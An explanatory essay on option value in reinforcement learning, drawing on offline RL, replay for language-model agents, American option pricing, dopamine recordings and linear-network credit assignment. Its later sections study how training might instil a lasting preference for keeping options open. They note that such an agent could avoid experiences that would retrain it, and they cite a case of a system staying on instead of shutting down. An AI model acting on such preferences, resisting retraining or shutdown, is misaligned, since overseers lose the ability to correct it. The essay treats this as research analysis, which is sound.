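When the lit door makes up 10% of the data, only Q-learning values the room above 0.6. CQL values it at 0.19, although the policy CQL is evaluating would earn 0.9. When the door never appears in the data, no training error offsets the penalty, which keeps lowering the door's value until training moves the policy away from the door.

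This is a reasonable trade-off if the agent can't check its guesses. CQL would lower the network's mistaken estimate of 1.3 for the third door, which nobody had opened, and the agent would use a door that the data cover. Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often learned policies with two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. They also show that a smaller α is enough when there is more data. With α = 0.01, the room in the 10% column would be worth 0.83, and waiting would beat committing.

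But such a method can't tell an option that nobody has used well from a bad one. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that CQL does worse on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random behaviour in the data rises. With such data, a method would have to find the good actions among many poor ones.

### Language-model agents

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes current language model training as "overwhelmingly on-policy". PPO and GRPO sample new answers from the current model, use them for a few updates and throw them away. This is simple, but it takes a lot of resources when an agent must search the web or run programs to complete each episode, so developers have been looking for ways to reuse old episodes.

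*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that replaying the most informative episodes most often, the standard technique from games, fails when applied directly to language models. An episode that was informative when stored may no longer be informative after the model changes, so the paper's method, FreshPER, lowers an episode's priority exponentially with its age. *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns that naively reusing old samples can cause *entropy collapse*, where the model puts nearly all its probability on a few ways of answering. The paper selects stored samples by difficulty and reports better convergence than existing on-policy and off-policy methods, with larger gains on hard problems.

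Even ordinary PPO is partly off-policy, because the model changes between the first and last update on a batch. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Performance under PPO improved quickly and then collapsed. In one failed run, the critic's advantage estimates became highly variable after about 250 updates, the share of valid search commands fell sharply, and the size of the updates exploded.

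They gave all the tokens in a turn (one stage of reasoning and tool use) the same weight, the geometric mean of their probability ratios, whereas PPO normally weights each token by its own ratio. They also shrank an update when PPO's cap on the ratios was removing a large part of it, which is a sign that the data no longer match the model. With both changes, training stayed stable on the two search benchmarks. It also stayed stable on mathematics problems in a system that collects data and trains at the same time, where ordinary PPO got worse late in training.

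They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. The table gives the average accuracy over five tests.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training, answering directly | 42.7 |
| No further training, reasoning step by step | 48.0 |
| Search-R1, an earlier search-training method, best checkpoint | 46.1 |
| GSPO, an existing stabilised version of GRPO | 51.6 |
| PPO with both changes | 53.9 |
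| GRPO with the second change only | 55.3 |

The gain of 9 points over Search-R1 somewhat overstates the progress, since Search-R1 did worse than the original model reasoning step by step. Its best checkpoint also came from the first pass through the data. The gain over GSPO is about 4 points.

These methods reuse old data, but they still evaluate and improve the model's own policy. None of them takes a maximum over actions, so a token that opens a useful line of reasoning gets credit only for what the old or current model did with it. Old data can still help the model learn to use an option. In the two-door problem, an agent that rarely waits gets little practice with the light. If it stores its few visits to the room and trains on each one many times, it can learn to open the lit door without waiting more often.

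Many replay methods keep mainly successful episodes. According to *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), replaying successes speeds up convergence, but old episodes may stop matching the policy as it changes. Keeping only successes can also make lucky outcomes look like skill. If the room had no light, the stored visits would all end with a reward of 1, and training on them without a correction would make waiting look worth 1 instead of 0.5. The agent would then wait when it should commit. With the light on, the agent correctly learns from the same replay that the lit door gives the reward, because it does so in every stored success.

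For ordinary text, the full credit Q-learning gives for keeping options open would be of little use, because V* is close to 1 for nearly every half-written answer. It could even do harm if V* is estimated inaccurately, because Q-learning takes the maximum over estimated values. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, and the highest of 100,000 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 4.4 standard deviations above zero. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum could be about 0.44 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

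The case is different for an agent that uses tools, because it can permanently lose an option by deleting a file or using up its last permitted search. V* drops after such a mistake. Unlike an on-policy critic, V* would credit the agent for keeping the file even if the current model would not have used it.

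## Has the difference been measured in markets and brains?

The difference has been measured in markets, where a contract's value depends on how well its owner will use the choice it gives, so the loss from using it badly can be measured in money. The evidence from brains is less settled. It comes from recordings of dopamine signals in monkeys and rats as they chose between rewards. Most of the results discussed here fit an on-policy value, but those of a 2007 rat study fit the value of the best option.

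### An American put

A *put* is a contract that gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the strike price is 1.10 and the share trades at 1.00, exercising the put is worth 0.10. The owner of a *European* put can exercise it only on its final date, while the owner of an *American* put can exercise it at any time up to then.

Exercising a put early is like committing in the two-door example, because it gives a certain payoff and ends the contract. Holding it is like waiting, because the share price may fall further, which makes the put worth more, or rise above the strike price, which makes it worthless. Holding also delays the payoff, so the owner loses the interest that money would have earned.

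Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, explain their pricing method with a three-year put on a share that starts at 1.00. The strike price is 1.10, the interest rate is 6%, and the owner can exercise at the end of each year. They simulate eight paths for the share price.

| Path | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Price, year 3 | Payoff if held to the end | Payoff under the estimated rule |
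|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 (year 3) |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 (year 1) |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.34 (year 1) |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 (year 1) |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0 | 0.22 (year 1) |

The method finds the exercise rule by working backwards. At year 2, the share price S is below the strike price on paths 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. A regression on these five paths estimates what holding is worth at each price, using the discounted year-3 payoffs:

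value of holding at year 2 ≈ −1.070 + 2.983·S − 1.814·S²

The rule exercises on path 4, where exercising gives 0.13 and holding is worth about 0.118, but holds on path 1, where exercising gives 0.02 and holding is worth 0.037. At year 1, the same steps use the payoffs that the later decisions would produce, and the rule exercises on paths 4, 6, 7 and 8.

The regression prevents the rule from using hindsight. On path 7 the rule takes 0.18 at year 1, although waiting another year would have brought 0.26, because nobody at year 1 knows which path the share is on. An owner who could see each path in advance would average 0.124.

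Discounting the payoffs and averaging over the eight paths gives 0.1144 for the estimated rule and 0.0564 for holding to the end. If the owner could also exercise today for 0.10, that would be better than holding the put to the end but worse than keeping it and following the rule. An owner who would follow the rule with probability k, and otherwise hold to the end, should keep the put only if k is above about 0.75.

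Eight paths are far too few to estimate a price accurately. The online notes *Pricing American Options by LSMC Method* repeat the paper's larger calculations with 100,000 paths and 50 exercise dates a year. In this example the strike price is 40, the share price is 36 and the volatility is 20% a year.

| Length of the put | Exercise today | Hold to the end | Follow the estimated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
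| 1 year | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.48 |
| 2 years | 4.00 | 3.76 | 4.83 |

A second year gives the owner more dates on which to exercise the put. This raises the put's value by 0.35 if the owner follows a good exercise rule, but lowers it by 0.08 if the owner always holds to the end, because the payoff arrives a year later. Additional choices can therefore lower the value for an unskilled owner, as the third door did for the exploring agent.

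### Pricing too low and pricing too high

Longstaff and Schwartz use the regression only to decide whether to exercise. The value they pass back to the previous year is the payoff that the exercise rule goes on to collect on that path. This corresponds to the full-return target of an on-policy critic, with the exercise rule as the policy. An estimated rule sometimes exercises at the wrong time and can't earn more on average than the best rule, so the resulting price tends to be too low.

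Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2001), in *Regression Methods for Pricing Complex American-Style Options*, also work backwards with a regression, but they pass back a maximum that includes the regression's own estimate:

target for holding = γ · max( payoff from exercising at the next date, estimated value of holding at the next date )

This is the Q-learning target for an agent with two actions, so maximisation bias tends to make it too high.

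For example, suppose exercising now gives 0.10, the true value of holding is 0.11, and the estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimate falls below 0.10 about 31% of the time, and the owner then exercises by mistake and loses 0.01. The average payoff is 0.107, but averaging the larger of 0.10 and the estimate gives 0.114. The true value, 0.110, lies between these two averages.

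The same effect appears in the eight-path example. At year 2 the rule is to hold the option on paths 1 and 3, where the regression estimates of the value of holding average 0.041 but the discounted payoffs average only 0.033. Passing back the estimates from the same regressions instead of the payoffs raises the price from 0.1144 to 0.1178.

Stentoft, in *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation*, compares the approach of Longstaff and Schwartz with an earlier one and relates both to the work of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. He traces the idea of combining simulation with regression back at least to Carriere's work in 1996. A better regression reduces errors in either direction. For instance, Huo (2023), in *Finite Difference Solution Ansatz approach in Least-Squares Monte Carlo*, builds the regression from exact solutions of simpler problems with fewer variables.

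The Longstaff–Schwartz method can also price too high, because it usually fits the exercise rule and measures its payoff on the same paths. On path 8, the put expires worthless if the owner doesn't exercise at year 1, and the regression includes that outcome. If we leave path 8 out, the regression on the other four paths gives holding a value of 0.224, just above the 0.22 from exercising, so the owner would hold and end up with nothing. Leaving out each of the other paths in turn changes no other decision, but in such a tiny sample this one change lowers the price from 0.1144 to 0.0885.

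Woo, Liu and Choi (2018) call this *look-ahead bias* and remove it by leaving out each path in turn, which avoids simulating a second set of paths. They show that in large samples the bias is proportional to the number of regression terms divided by the number of paths. It is therefore small for a simple put with 100,000 paths, but they find that the standard method significantly overvalues some options on several assets at once.

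Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found that the error can grow exponentially with the number of exercise dates if the regression uses an arbitrary set of share prices, but stays bounded if the prices come from simulated paths. Off-policy learning has a similar problem when the data don't match the states that the policy would visit.

In one respect, though, option pricing is much easier than training an agent. The owner's decisions don't affect the share price, so we can use a single set of paths to calculate what every exercise rule would have earned. Even when a rule exercises the put, we can still estimate what holding it would have been worth, whereas an agent has to enter the two-door room to learn how to use the light. The pricing errors therefore come from the regression and the sampling, and we can't use them to estimate how much value a trained agent would store for an option it has rarely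 used.

### Owners who don't exercise

These prices are based on the assumption that owners exercise well, but many don't. The clearest cases involve *calls*, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. When a company pays a dividend, its share price falls by about the amount of the dividend, and call owners aren't compensated. Exercising the day before the price falls can therefore be profitable.

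Suppose a call has a strike price of 50, the share trades at 70 and the dividend is 1. Exercising the day before the ex-dividend date gives 20. An owner who waits will have a call on a share worth 69, so the call is worth 19 plus a little for the chance of later gains, say 0.10. Forgetting to exercise costs 0.90.

Veronika Pool, Hans Stoll and Robert Whaley studied such calls from January 1996 to June 2006. According to Vanderbilt University's *Retail investors losing big bucks by failing to exercise call options*, they found that more than half of the calls went unexercised, at a cost of more than $491 million. Whaley attributed some of the loss to trading costs, but he thought a substantial part was due to ignorance of how calls work, lazy monitoring or "simple irrationality". The money would normally go to the calls' sellers, but professional traders captured virtually all of it. Aretz,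 Garrett and Gazi (2020) write that many studies suggest investors in American options often exercise too late.

Barraclough and Whaley (2013), in *Put Option Exercise and Short Stock Interest Arbitrage*, found the same failure with puts. Between January 1996 and September 2008, owners left more than 3.96 million puts unexercised when they should have exercised them early, and lost $1.9 billion in interest, or about $480 per put. These were just over 3.7% of all puts outstanding. That percentage can't be compared with the one for calls, because the total includes puts that nobody should have exercised yet.

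Finance researchers disagree about how many of these decisions are mistakes. An owner who has to pay to exercise and then trade the shares may do better to forgo a small gain. Vanderbilt University's *Failure to Exercise* gives trading costs as one possible explanation for the unexercised puts. The usual estimates compare owners' decisions with a textbook rule, so some of the measured loss may be trading costs.

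To the extent that the textbook rule is right, the loss directly measures V* − V^π for these owners. But the market price of a call needn't fall to match a careless owner's V^π, because that owner can sell the call to someone who will exercise it properly. An agent in the two-door room can't sell its place to a better agent, so its options are worth only what it will earn from them.

### What dopamine neurons signal

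Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward, much like the TD error. Suppose an animal is waiting for a trial to begin and two images appear, each of which it has learned to associate with some chance of juice. No reward has arrived yet, and the animal couldn't have predicted which images would appear. The TD error at that moment is therefore the discounted value of the new situation minus a constant, so the size of the neurons' response can show what value the brain has stored for the choice.

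Genela Morris and colleagues tested this in monkeys in 2006. Four images gave juice with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In most trials a monkey saw one image and responded to it. In occasional decision trials it saw two and had to choose between them after a couple of seconds. The monkeys knew the images well but chose each one roughly in proportion to how often it gave juice. This reduced how much juice they got but gave the researchers trials in which a monkey chose the worse option.

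Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006) set out in *Choice values* what each learning rule would predict. The table applies their reasoning to a monkey that sees the images with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and picks the better one three-quarters of the time.

| Value stored for the pair | Learning rule | Signal before it picks the 0.75 image | Signal before it picks the 0.25 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the monkey's choices | Actor-critic | 0.625 | 0.625 |
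| Value of the better image | Q-learning | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value of the image it will choose | Sarsa | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The recordings fit the bottom row. Within about 200 milliseconds, the response to a pair was nearly the same as the response to the chosen image alone. When the monkey was about to pick the worse image, the better image beside it added almost nothing to the average signal.

The actor-critic and Sarsa signals differ from trial to trial, but both average 0.625 over the monkey's choices, which is V^π for the pair. Only the Q-learning signal would equal V*. So the important contrast for testing whether the brain values options it doesn't use is between the row for the better image and either of the other two rows.

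Niv and colleagues caution that responses varied much more in decision trials than in single-image trials, so the averages may hide events such as a monkey changing its mind. They also note that the monkeys had practised for so long that they learned nothing during the recordings. The neurons' error signals therefore seemed to have no effect on behaviour at the time, and the experiment couldn't show them changing stored values.

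### The studies that disagree

Matthew Roesch, Donna Calu and Geoffrey Schoenbaum got a different result in 2007 when they recorded dopamine neurons in rats choosing between rewards that differed in size or delay. When the rats had a free choice, the response to the cue matched the value of the better option, as Q-learning predicts, even when the rat went on to choose the other one.

Hollon (2015), in *Mesolimbic dopamine transmission during decisions involving cost-benefit tradeoffs*, studied this conflict with a different method, measuring rapid changes in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that many dopamine neurons connect to, while rats chose between options with different costs and benefits. The dopamine released when the cues appeared reflected the stored value of the option the rat chose. He concluded that dopamine follows an on-policy rule and that other parts of the brain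 have already made the choice by the time dopamine is released.

Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, recorded 99 neurons in two monkeys that were still learning. In each trial a monkey chose between a familiar image and a new one. The familiar image gave a large drink half the time and a small one otherwise, while the new image gave the large drink with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. At first the monkeys nearly always tried the new image. After about five trials they chose the better image 75% of the time.

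The neurons responded more strongly when the monkey chose the better image, which agrees with Morris and colleagues. But the response also depended on the rejected image. When the monkey chose the familiar image, the response was larger if the new image was poor than if it was good. The value of the chosen image minus the value of the other one explained 91% of the variation in the average response, compared with 65% for the chosen value alone.

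The large drink was 0.4 ml and the small one 0.1 ml, so the familiar image was worth 0.25 ml on average. When the monkey chose the familiar image over a new one, the chosen value minus the unchosen value was +0.075 ml if the new image was worth 0.175 ml and −0.075 ml if it was worth 0.325 ml. A better alternative that the monkey didn't take therefore lowered the signal, whereas under Q-learning it would have raised it. The difference between the two values is also twice the amount by which the chosen image's value exceeds the pair's average, so the signal looks more like the advantage used to train an actor than like the value of a state.

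This result comes from averages over many neurons. The difference between the two values predicted the individual responses of only 15 of the 99 neurons.

The studies may disagree for several reasons. One is timing, because a response that comes before the animal has decided can only reflect the options on offer. In the recordings by Lak and colleagues, the first part of the response (0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the images appeared) reflected how new the images were, and only the later part depended on the choice. The species, the amount of training and the kind of reward also differed between studies, and Hollon measured dopamine release while the others measured the firing of neurons.

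The number of informative trials may matter too. Q-learning and Sarsa predict the same signal whenever the animal picks the better option, so only trials where it picks the worse one can distinguish them. Well-trained animals rarely do that. An animal may also pick the "worse" option because it values that option more highly at that moment. None of these studies settles which explanation is right.

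They also don't test option value as defined earlier, because the animals learned nothing new between seeing the options and choosing. A direct test would use cues that come before the choice, like the start of the two-door problem. One cue would lead to a room where a light shows the right door, and another straight to a fixed reward. If the animal used the light badly, an on-policy signal for the first cue would be low, while a signal based on V* would be high.

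Even a clear answer might not explain the animals' choices. Hollon found that the stored values signaled by dopamine ranked the options differently from the rats' preferences, so those values can't be the only basis for the rats' decisions.

We learn little about artificial agents from the dopamine recordings. An agent's learning rule is visible in its training code, which shows whether the critic's target contains a maximum, an average or a sampled return. But the code doesn't show which values the trained network will act on in a new situation, and neither the recordings nor the losses of careless investors help to predict that.

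## Would a trained network come to value options in general?

A trained network could come to value options in general, because it shares what it learns across states. The credit that particular options earn can therefore attach to a general feature such as "many choices remain". The amount depends largely on how well the agent used its options in training. It is less clear whether that credit would become a lasting preference.

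### How credit spreads between states

Many of the earlier calculations stored a separate value for each state, so practice in one room taught the agent nothing about another. A network instead describes each state s by a set of features φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. In the simplest case, its value estimate is a weighted sum of them:

V(s) = Σ_i w_i · φ_i(s)

When the return from s exceeds the estimate by δ, training with learning rate η moves each weight w_i by ηδφ_i(s). This changes the estimate for any other state s′ by

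ηδ · Σ_i φ_i(s) · φ_i(s′)

For example, let the features be a constant 1 and the number of prizes on offer, with η = 0.01. If a state with three prizes turns out 0.1 better than expected, its estimate rises by 0.001 · (1 + 9) = 0.010. The estimate for a state with four prizes rises by 0.001 · (1 + 12) = 0.013, even if the agent has never visited that state. A deep network also learns the features, but its estimates for similar states still move together.

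### A small regression

Suppose that states offer one, two or three prizes, equally often, and that each prize's size is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent sees the prizes, takes one, and the episode ends. The critic estimates the return before the prizes appear, so its only input is the number of prizes, n.

An agent that takes the best prize earns n/(n + 1) on average, and one that picks at random earns 1/2 whatever n is. A third agent in the table picks at random 40% of the time and otherwise takes the best. For three points one unit apart, the slope of the best-fitting line is half the difference between the last value and the first, so for the best agent it is (0.75 − 0.5)/2 = 0.125.

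| How the agent picks | Average return with 1, 2 and 3 prizes | Weight per prize | Fitted value with 2 prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best | 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| At random 40% of the time | 0.50, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.58 |
| Always at random | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three agents had the same options, but the weight on the number of prizes increases with how skillfully they used them. If an agent picks at random with probability u, the weight is 0.125 · (1 − u).

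These weights can change what an agent does somewhere new. Suppose the agents meet the two-door problem for the first time and treat the doors as prizes. The most skilled agent values the room at 0.64 and waits, while the second agent values it at 0.58 and commits, which earns 0.6. If the light in the room is broken, waiting earns only 0.5, so the most skilled agent earns 0.1 less than it would have by committing, because it relied on what it learned elsewhere.

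The straight line is also inaccurate outside the training range. For the skilled agent, it gives five prizes a value of 1.01, although no prize is larger than 1 and the true average is 0.83. An agent that relied on such a critic would give up too much to get a very large number of choices.

The number of prizes raises the critic's estimate only because the critic doesn't receive their sizes. If it did, the value for the skilled agent would be the size of the best prize, however many there were. For the agent that picks at random 40% of the time, extra prizes would even lower the value, as the third door did for the exploring agent. With a best prize of 0.9, that agent earns 0.90 on average if it is the only prize and 0.78 if there are two others.

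### Credit for options the agent never used

The weight doesn't always reflect the agent's skill. Suppose training contains only two kinds of place. One is a dead end with no doors, worth 0. The other is a hall with three doors, one of them red, where the agent always opens the red door and earns 1. The critic's features are the number of doors and whether one is red.

Any weights that give the hall an estimated value of 1 fit these data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights settles on 0.3 per door and 0.1 for red, because it gives more weight to features with larger values. The number of doors therefore accounts for 0.9 of the hall's estimated value, even though the agent never opened the two doors that weren't red. With these weights, a hall with three doors and no red one has an estimated value of 0.9, and a corridor with only a red door has 0.4, but their true values are 0 and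 1.

One corridor with a red door in the training data would correct this and move all the credit to red. As in the CoinRun example, two explanations fit the same experience. A general feature can therefore gain value because the agent used many options well, or because having many options happened to coincide with something else that led to reward.

### Mobility in chess

The nearest measured case comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself. Part of its network, the value head, predicts the result of the game from the current position. The value head trains on the results of AlphaZero's own recent games, so it learns something close to an on-policy value for a player that also searches ahead.

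*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examines how this value develops over a million training steps. The researchers approximated the value head's output with a weighted combination of six scores from another chess program, Stockfish. One score, *mobility*, measures how freely a player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and scaled the scores to make the weights comparable.

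Material, the balance of pieces on the board, began to predict AlphaZero's value estimates after 16,000 training steps. Mobility, king safety and threats did so from 32,000 steps. Mobility, a general measure of available moves, therefore predicts a trained network's value even when the fit includes material and the other scores. AlphaZero's search uses the value head during play, so the value given to mobility affects its moves.

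The order fits the regression above, since a player has to be able to use extra moves before they are worth much. But mobility also correlates with control of the board and attacking chances, which the other scores may capture only partly. The paper cautions that a fit in its related tests of what the network represents can't distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. The researchers also didn't compare the values of two players who had the same moves available but used them with different skill.

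### From credit to preference

An agent with a lasting preference for options would give up reward to keep choices open even when it had no prospect of using them. In the argument that training could produce this preference, an agent that uses many different options well earns more where it has more choices, so its critic gives the number of choices a positive weight. The actor would then learn to favour actions that lead to more choices. Because the actor also shares what it learns across states, it would favour such actions even where extra choices are useless.

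Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* supports part of this argument. He holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained agent needn't value reward itself. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its rubbish-handling computations, but won't necessarily make it want to press its own reward button. On this view, a habit of heading for places with more choices would grow stronger if it was active when the agent earned reward, but so would narrower habits that led to the same reward, such as heading for one particular room.

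He also suggests that networks learn most easily in terms of concepts they already have. Someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from large furry animals in general. In 2025, Turner added that he hadn't originally understood the effect of pretraining, which makes a language model familiar with the idea of reward before reinforcement learning starts. Pretraining seems to do the same for options. A language model has read plenty of advice about keeping options open, so reinforcement learning might only have to strengthen an idea it already has.

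Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives cached value a larger role. His model agent keeps using a learned value function to score the thoughts and plans it considers, including abstract ones. When things go better than expected, whatever thought is active gains value. For example, when Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After a while he was pulling it out without knowing why, because the act had acquired a value of its own. He thinks the brain's algorithms make no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. An agent like this could come to value "keep my choices open" for its own sake.

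Turner and Byrnes agree that a trained agent may value something other than its reward, but they discuss agents that would store this preference in different places. Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, where reward shapes the policy directly. Byrnes's agent uses its stored values whenever it plans, as AlphaZero does in its search.

### Why the preference might not form or last

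Developers usually drop the critic after training, so in a PPO-trained agent the preference could remain only in the actor, which doesn't store how much the options were worth. Suppose the actor chooses between a room with one prize and a room with three, and neither has an entry penalty. The advantage estimates favour the larger room on average, so training keeps making that choice more likely, whether the extra prizes are worth 0.25 or 0.01. If entering the larger room later carries a penalty of 0.4, the actor hasn't learned from that training that the penalty outweighs the extra prizes. An actor trained with a range of entry penalties would have learned when to refuse.

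The actor may also tie the habit to familiar settings. Suppose a network has one weight for the number of choices in general and a separate weight for the number of choices in each setting it recognises, such as chess or shopping. Training determines only the sum of the two in each setting, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. If choices were worth 0.125 each in all k training settings, the general weight ends up at

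0.125 · k/(k + 1)

The general weight is 0.0625 after one setting and 0.114 after ten. Only this weight applies in a new setting, so an agent that learned to use its options in many settings would keep nearly all of the credit there. If extra choices helped in only one of the ten settings, the general weight would be 0.011. Real networks are not linear and may divide the credit differently, but the calculation shows why a general preference is more likely to come from broad training than from a single game.

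If an agent often gave up reward during training to keep useless options open, the updates would also make it do so less often. A general preference for keeping options open is therefore most likely to persist where it was harmless in training, and to cause trouble only in new situations.

The preference may also fade after training if the agent keeps learning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a learning process that continually adjusts the agent's desires toward the reward function. Continued training would correct an outdated value placed on extra choices, just as it corrects a lagging critic. But developers often freeze a language model's weights before release, and then a habit stored in those weights doesn't fade.

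An agent that valued open options might avoid experiences that would teach it to stop valuing them. Byrnes points out that people avoid addictive drugs because they can foresee how the drugs would change what they want. To do the same, the agent would need to understand its own training and have some control over it.

Finally, an agent that plans doesn't need a cached preference for options. It can work out that three unseen prizes are worth 0.25 more than one, and that three prizes it already knows to be identical are worth no more than one. It would keep useful options open but wouldn't give up reward to keep useless ones. Such an agent could still seek a great deal of money or computing power because its plans called for it. Seeing an agent keep useful options open therefore doesn't show whether it is planning or following a habit from training.

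### When a means becomes an end

Treating options as an end could do a lot of damage, even if the agent also kept its original goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a closely related problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and that function may reward things people want only as a means to something else.

Their example has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to the *instrumental goal*, which has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

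With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a full round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the agent receives a mixture of reward and optimal value instead of the true reward:

mixed reward = (1 − β) · reward + β · V*

The instrumental goal has a high optimal value because it is one step from the terminal goal. Measured from the common state, its value is 16.8 and the terminal goal's is 18.9. With β = 0.15, staying at the instrumental goal gives a mixed reward of 1.66 per step, while going round gives 1.26. The best policy for the mixed reward is therefore to stay forever, which is the worst policy for the true reward. The best policy switches at β ≈ 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, putting about 1% of the weight on value is enough to cause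 the switch. Marklund and his co-authors prove that any fixed degree of mixing leads to this failure if M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also show how an ordinary method of reward learning can produce the mixture. Suppose a person compares two short clips that start in the same state and end in different ones, and prefers the clip whose final state has better prospects. The usual algorithm assumes that the person judges only the rewards within the clips, so it records those prospects as reward. With enough single-step comparisons that together connect all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value.

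An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often visit states with high reward but can easily revisit states with high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues find both properties in an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In their hypothetical case, people want a system to shut itself down. If the learned reward also rewards steps towards shutdown, the system may stay on to keep collecting that reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems.

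Open options fit both properties well. An agent can often keep its options open for as long as it likes, but can exercise many of them only once. Suppose an agent received the regression's weight of 0.125 per available prize as a reward at every step. In a room with three prizes, it would collect 0.375 per step by taking none. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 3.75, while taking the best prize and ending the episode is worth 0.75 on average.

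An ordinary critic doesn't have this effect, because its estimates reach the actor only as the difference γV(s′) − V(s) in the TD error. An agent that stays where it is gets no credit for the state's high value, since V(s′) and V(s) are the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that developers can add bonuses of this form to a reward without changing which policies are best. A related safeguard is to use an action's optimal advantage as the reward, but Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that advantage.

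A learned value would do damage if something added it up at every step as though it were reward. A developer could cause this by training a new agent on an old critic's estimates, or by adding a reward bonus for every option that remains open. A planning agent could cause it by mistakenly summing the stored values of all the states along a plan, instead of summing the rewards and adding the stored value of the last state once. If Byrnes is right that credit can turn means into ends, an agent could also learn "having many choices" as one of its goals, and would then count it at every moment.

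### What experiments have tested

Two recent studies of language models address closely related questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models value states for what they lead to. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. In one scenario, the first starting state leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the good outcome has a value of 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should have values of 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers worked out each model's preferences among all four states and checked how closely they fit a value function of this kind. The fit was closer in more capable models.

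This suggests that language models can value a state as a means, but the scenarios contain no actions, so chance alone decides what follows each starting state. Optimal and on-policy value are therefore equal, and no state has any option value. The models might also have worked out the values on the spot instead of relying on credit assigned during training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing how an agent treats a means that has become useless. A language-model agent had to reach a goal in a grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the key, which still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour.

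An agent that planned well would have ignored the useless key, so this agent seems to value keys because they used to earn it reward. However, it may have learned from text about games that keys are worth picking up, without ever having earned reward by using one. The experiment also tested the agent's response to one familiar object rather than to the number of choices available.

None of these experiments isolates a general preference for options, and a search for other work from 2025 and 2026 found none that does. A direct test would have to vary the agent's skill while keeping its options the same. Researchers could train three groups of agents on the prize rooms. The environment would never replace the first group's picks with random ones, would replace the second group's 40% of the time, and would always replace the third group's. Researchers could then put all three groups in a new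 setting where every prize is visibly identical and entering a larger room carries a reward penalty.

Agents that plan would give up no reward for extra choices in any group. Agents with a cached value for extra choices would give up as much as about 0.125 per extra prize in the first group, 0.075 in the second and nothing in the third. Training them in more settings beforehand should bring the amounts closer to those figures. If the agents had stored only a habit in the actor, the amount might depend more on whether extra choices had ever required giving up reward in training.
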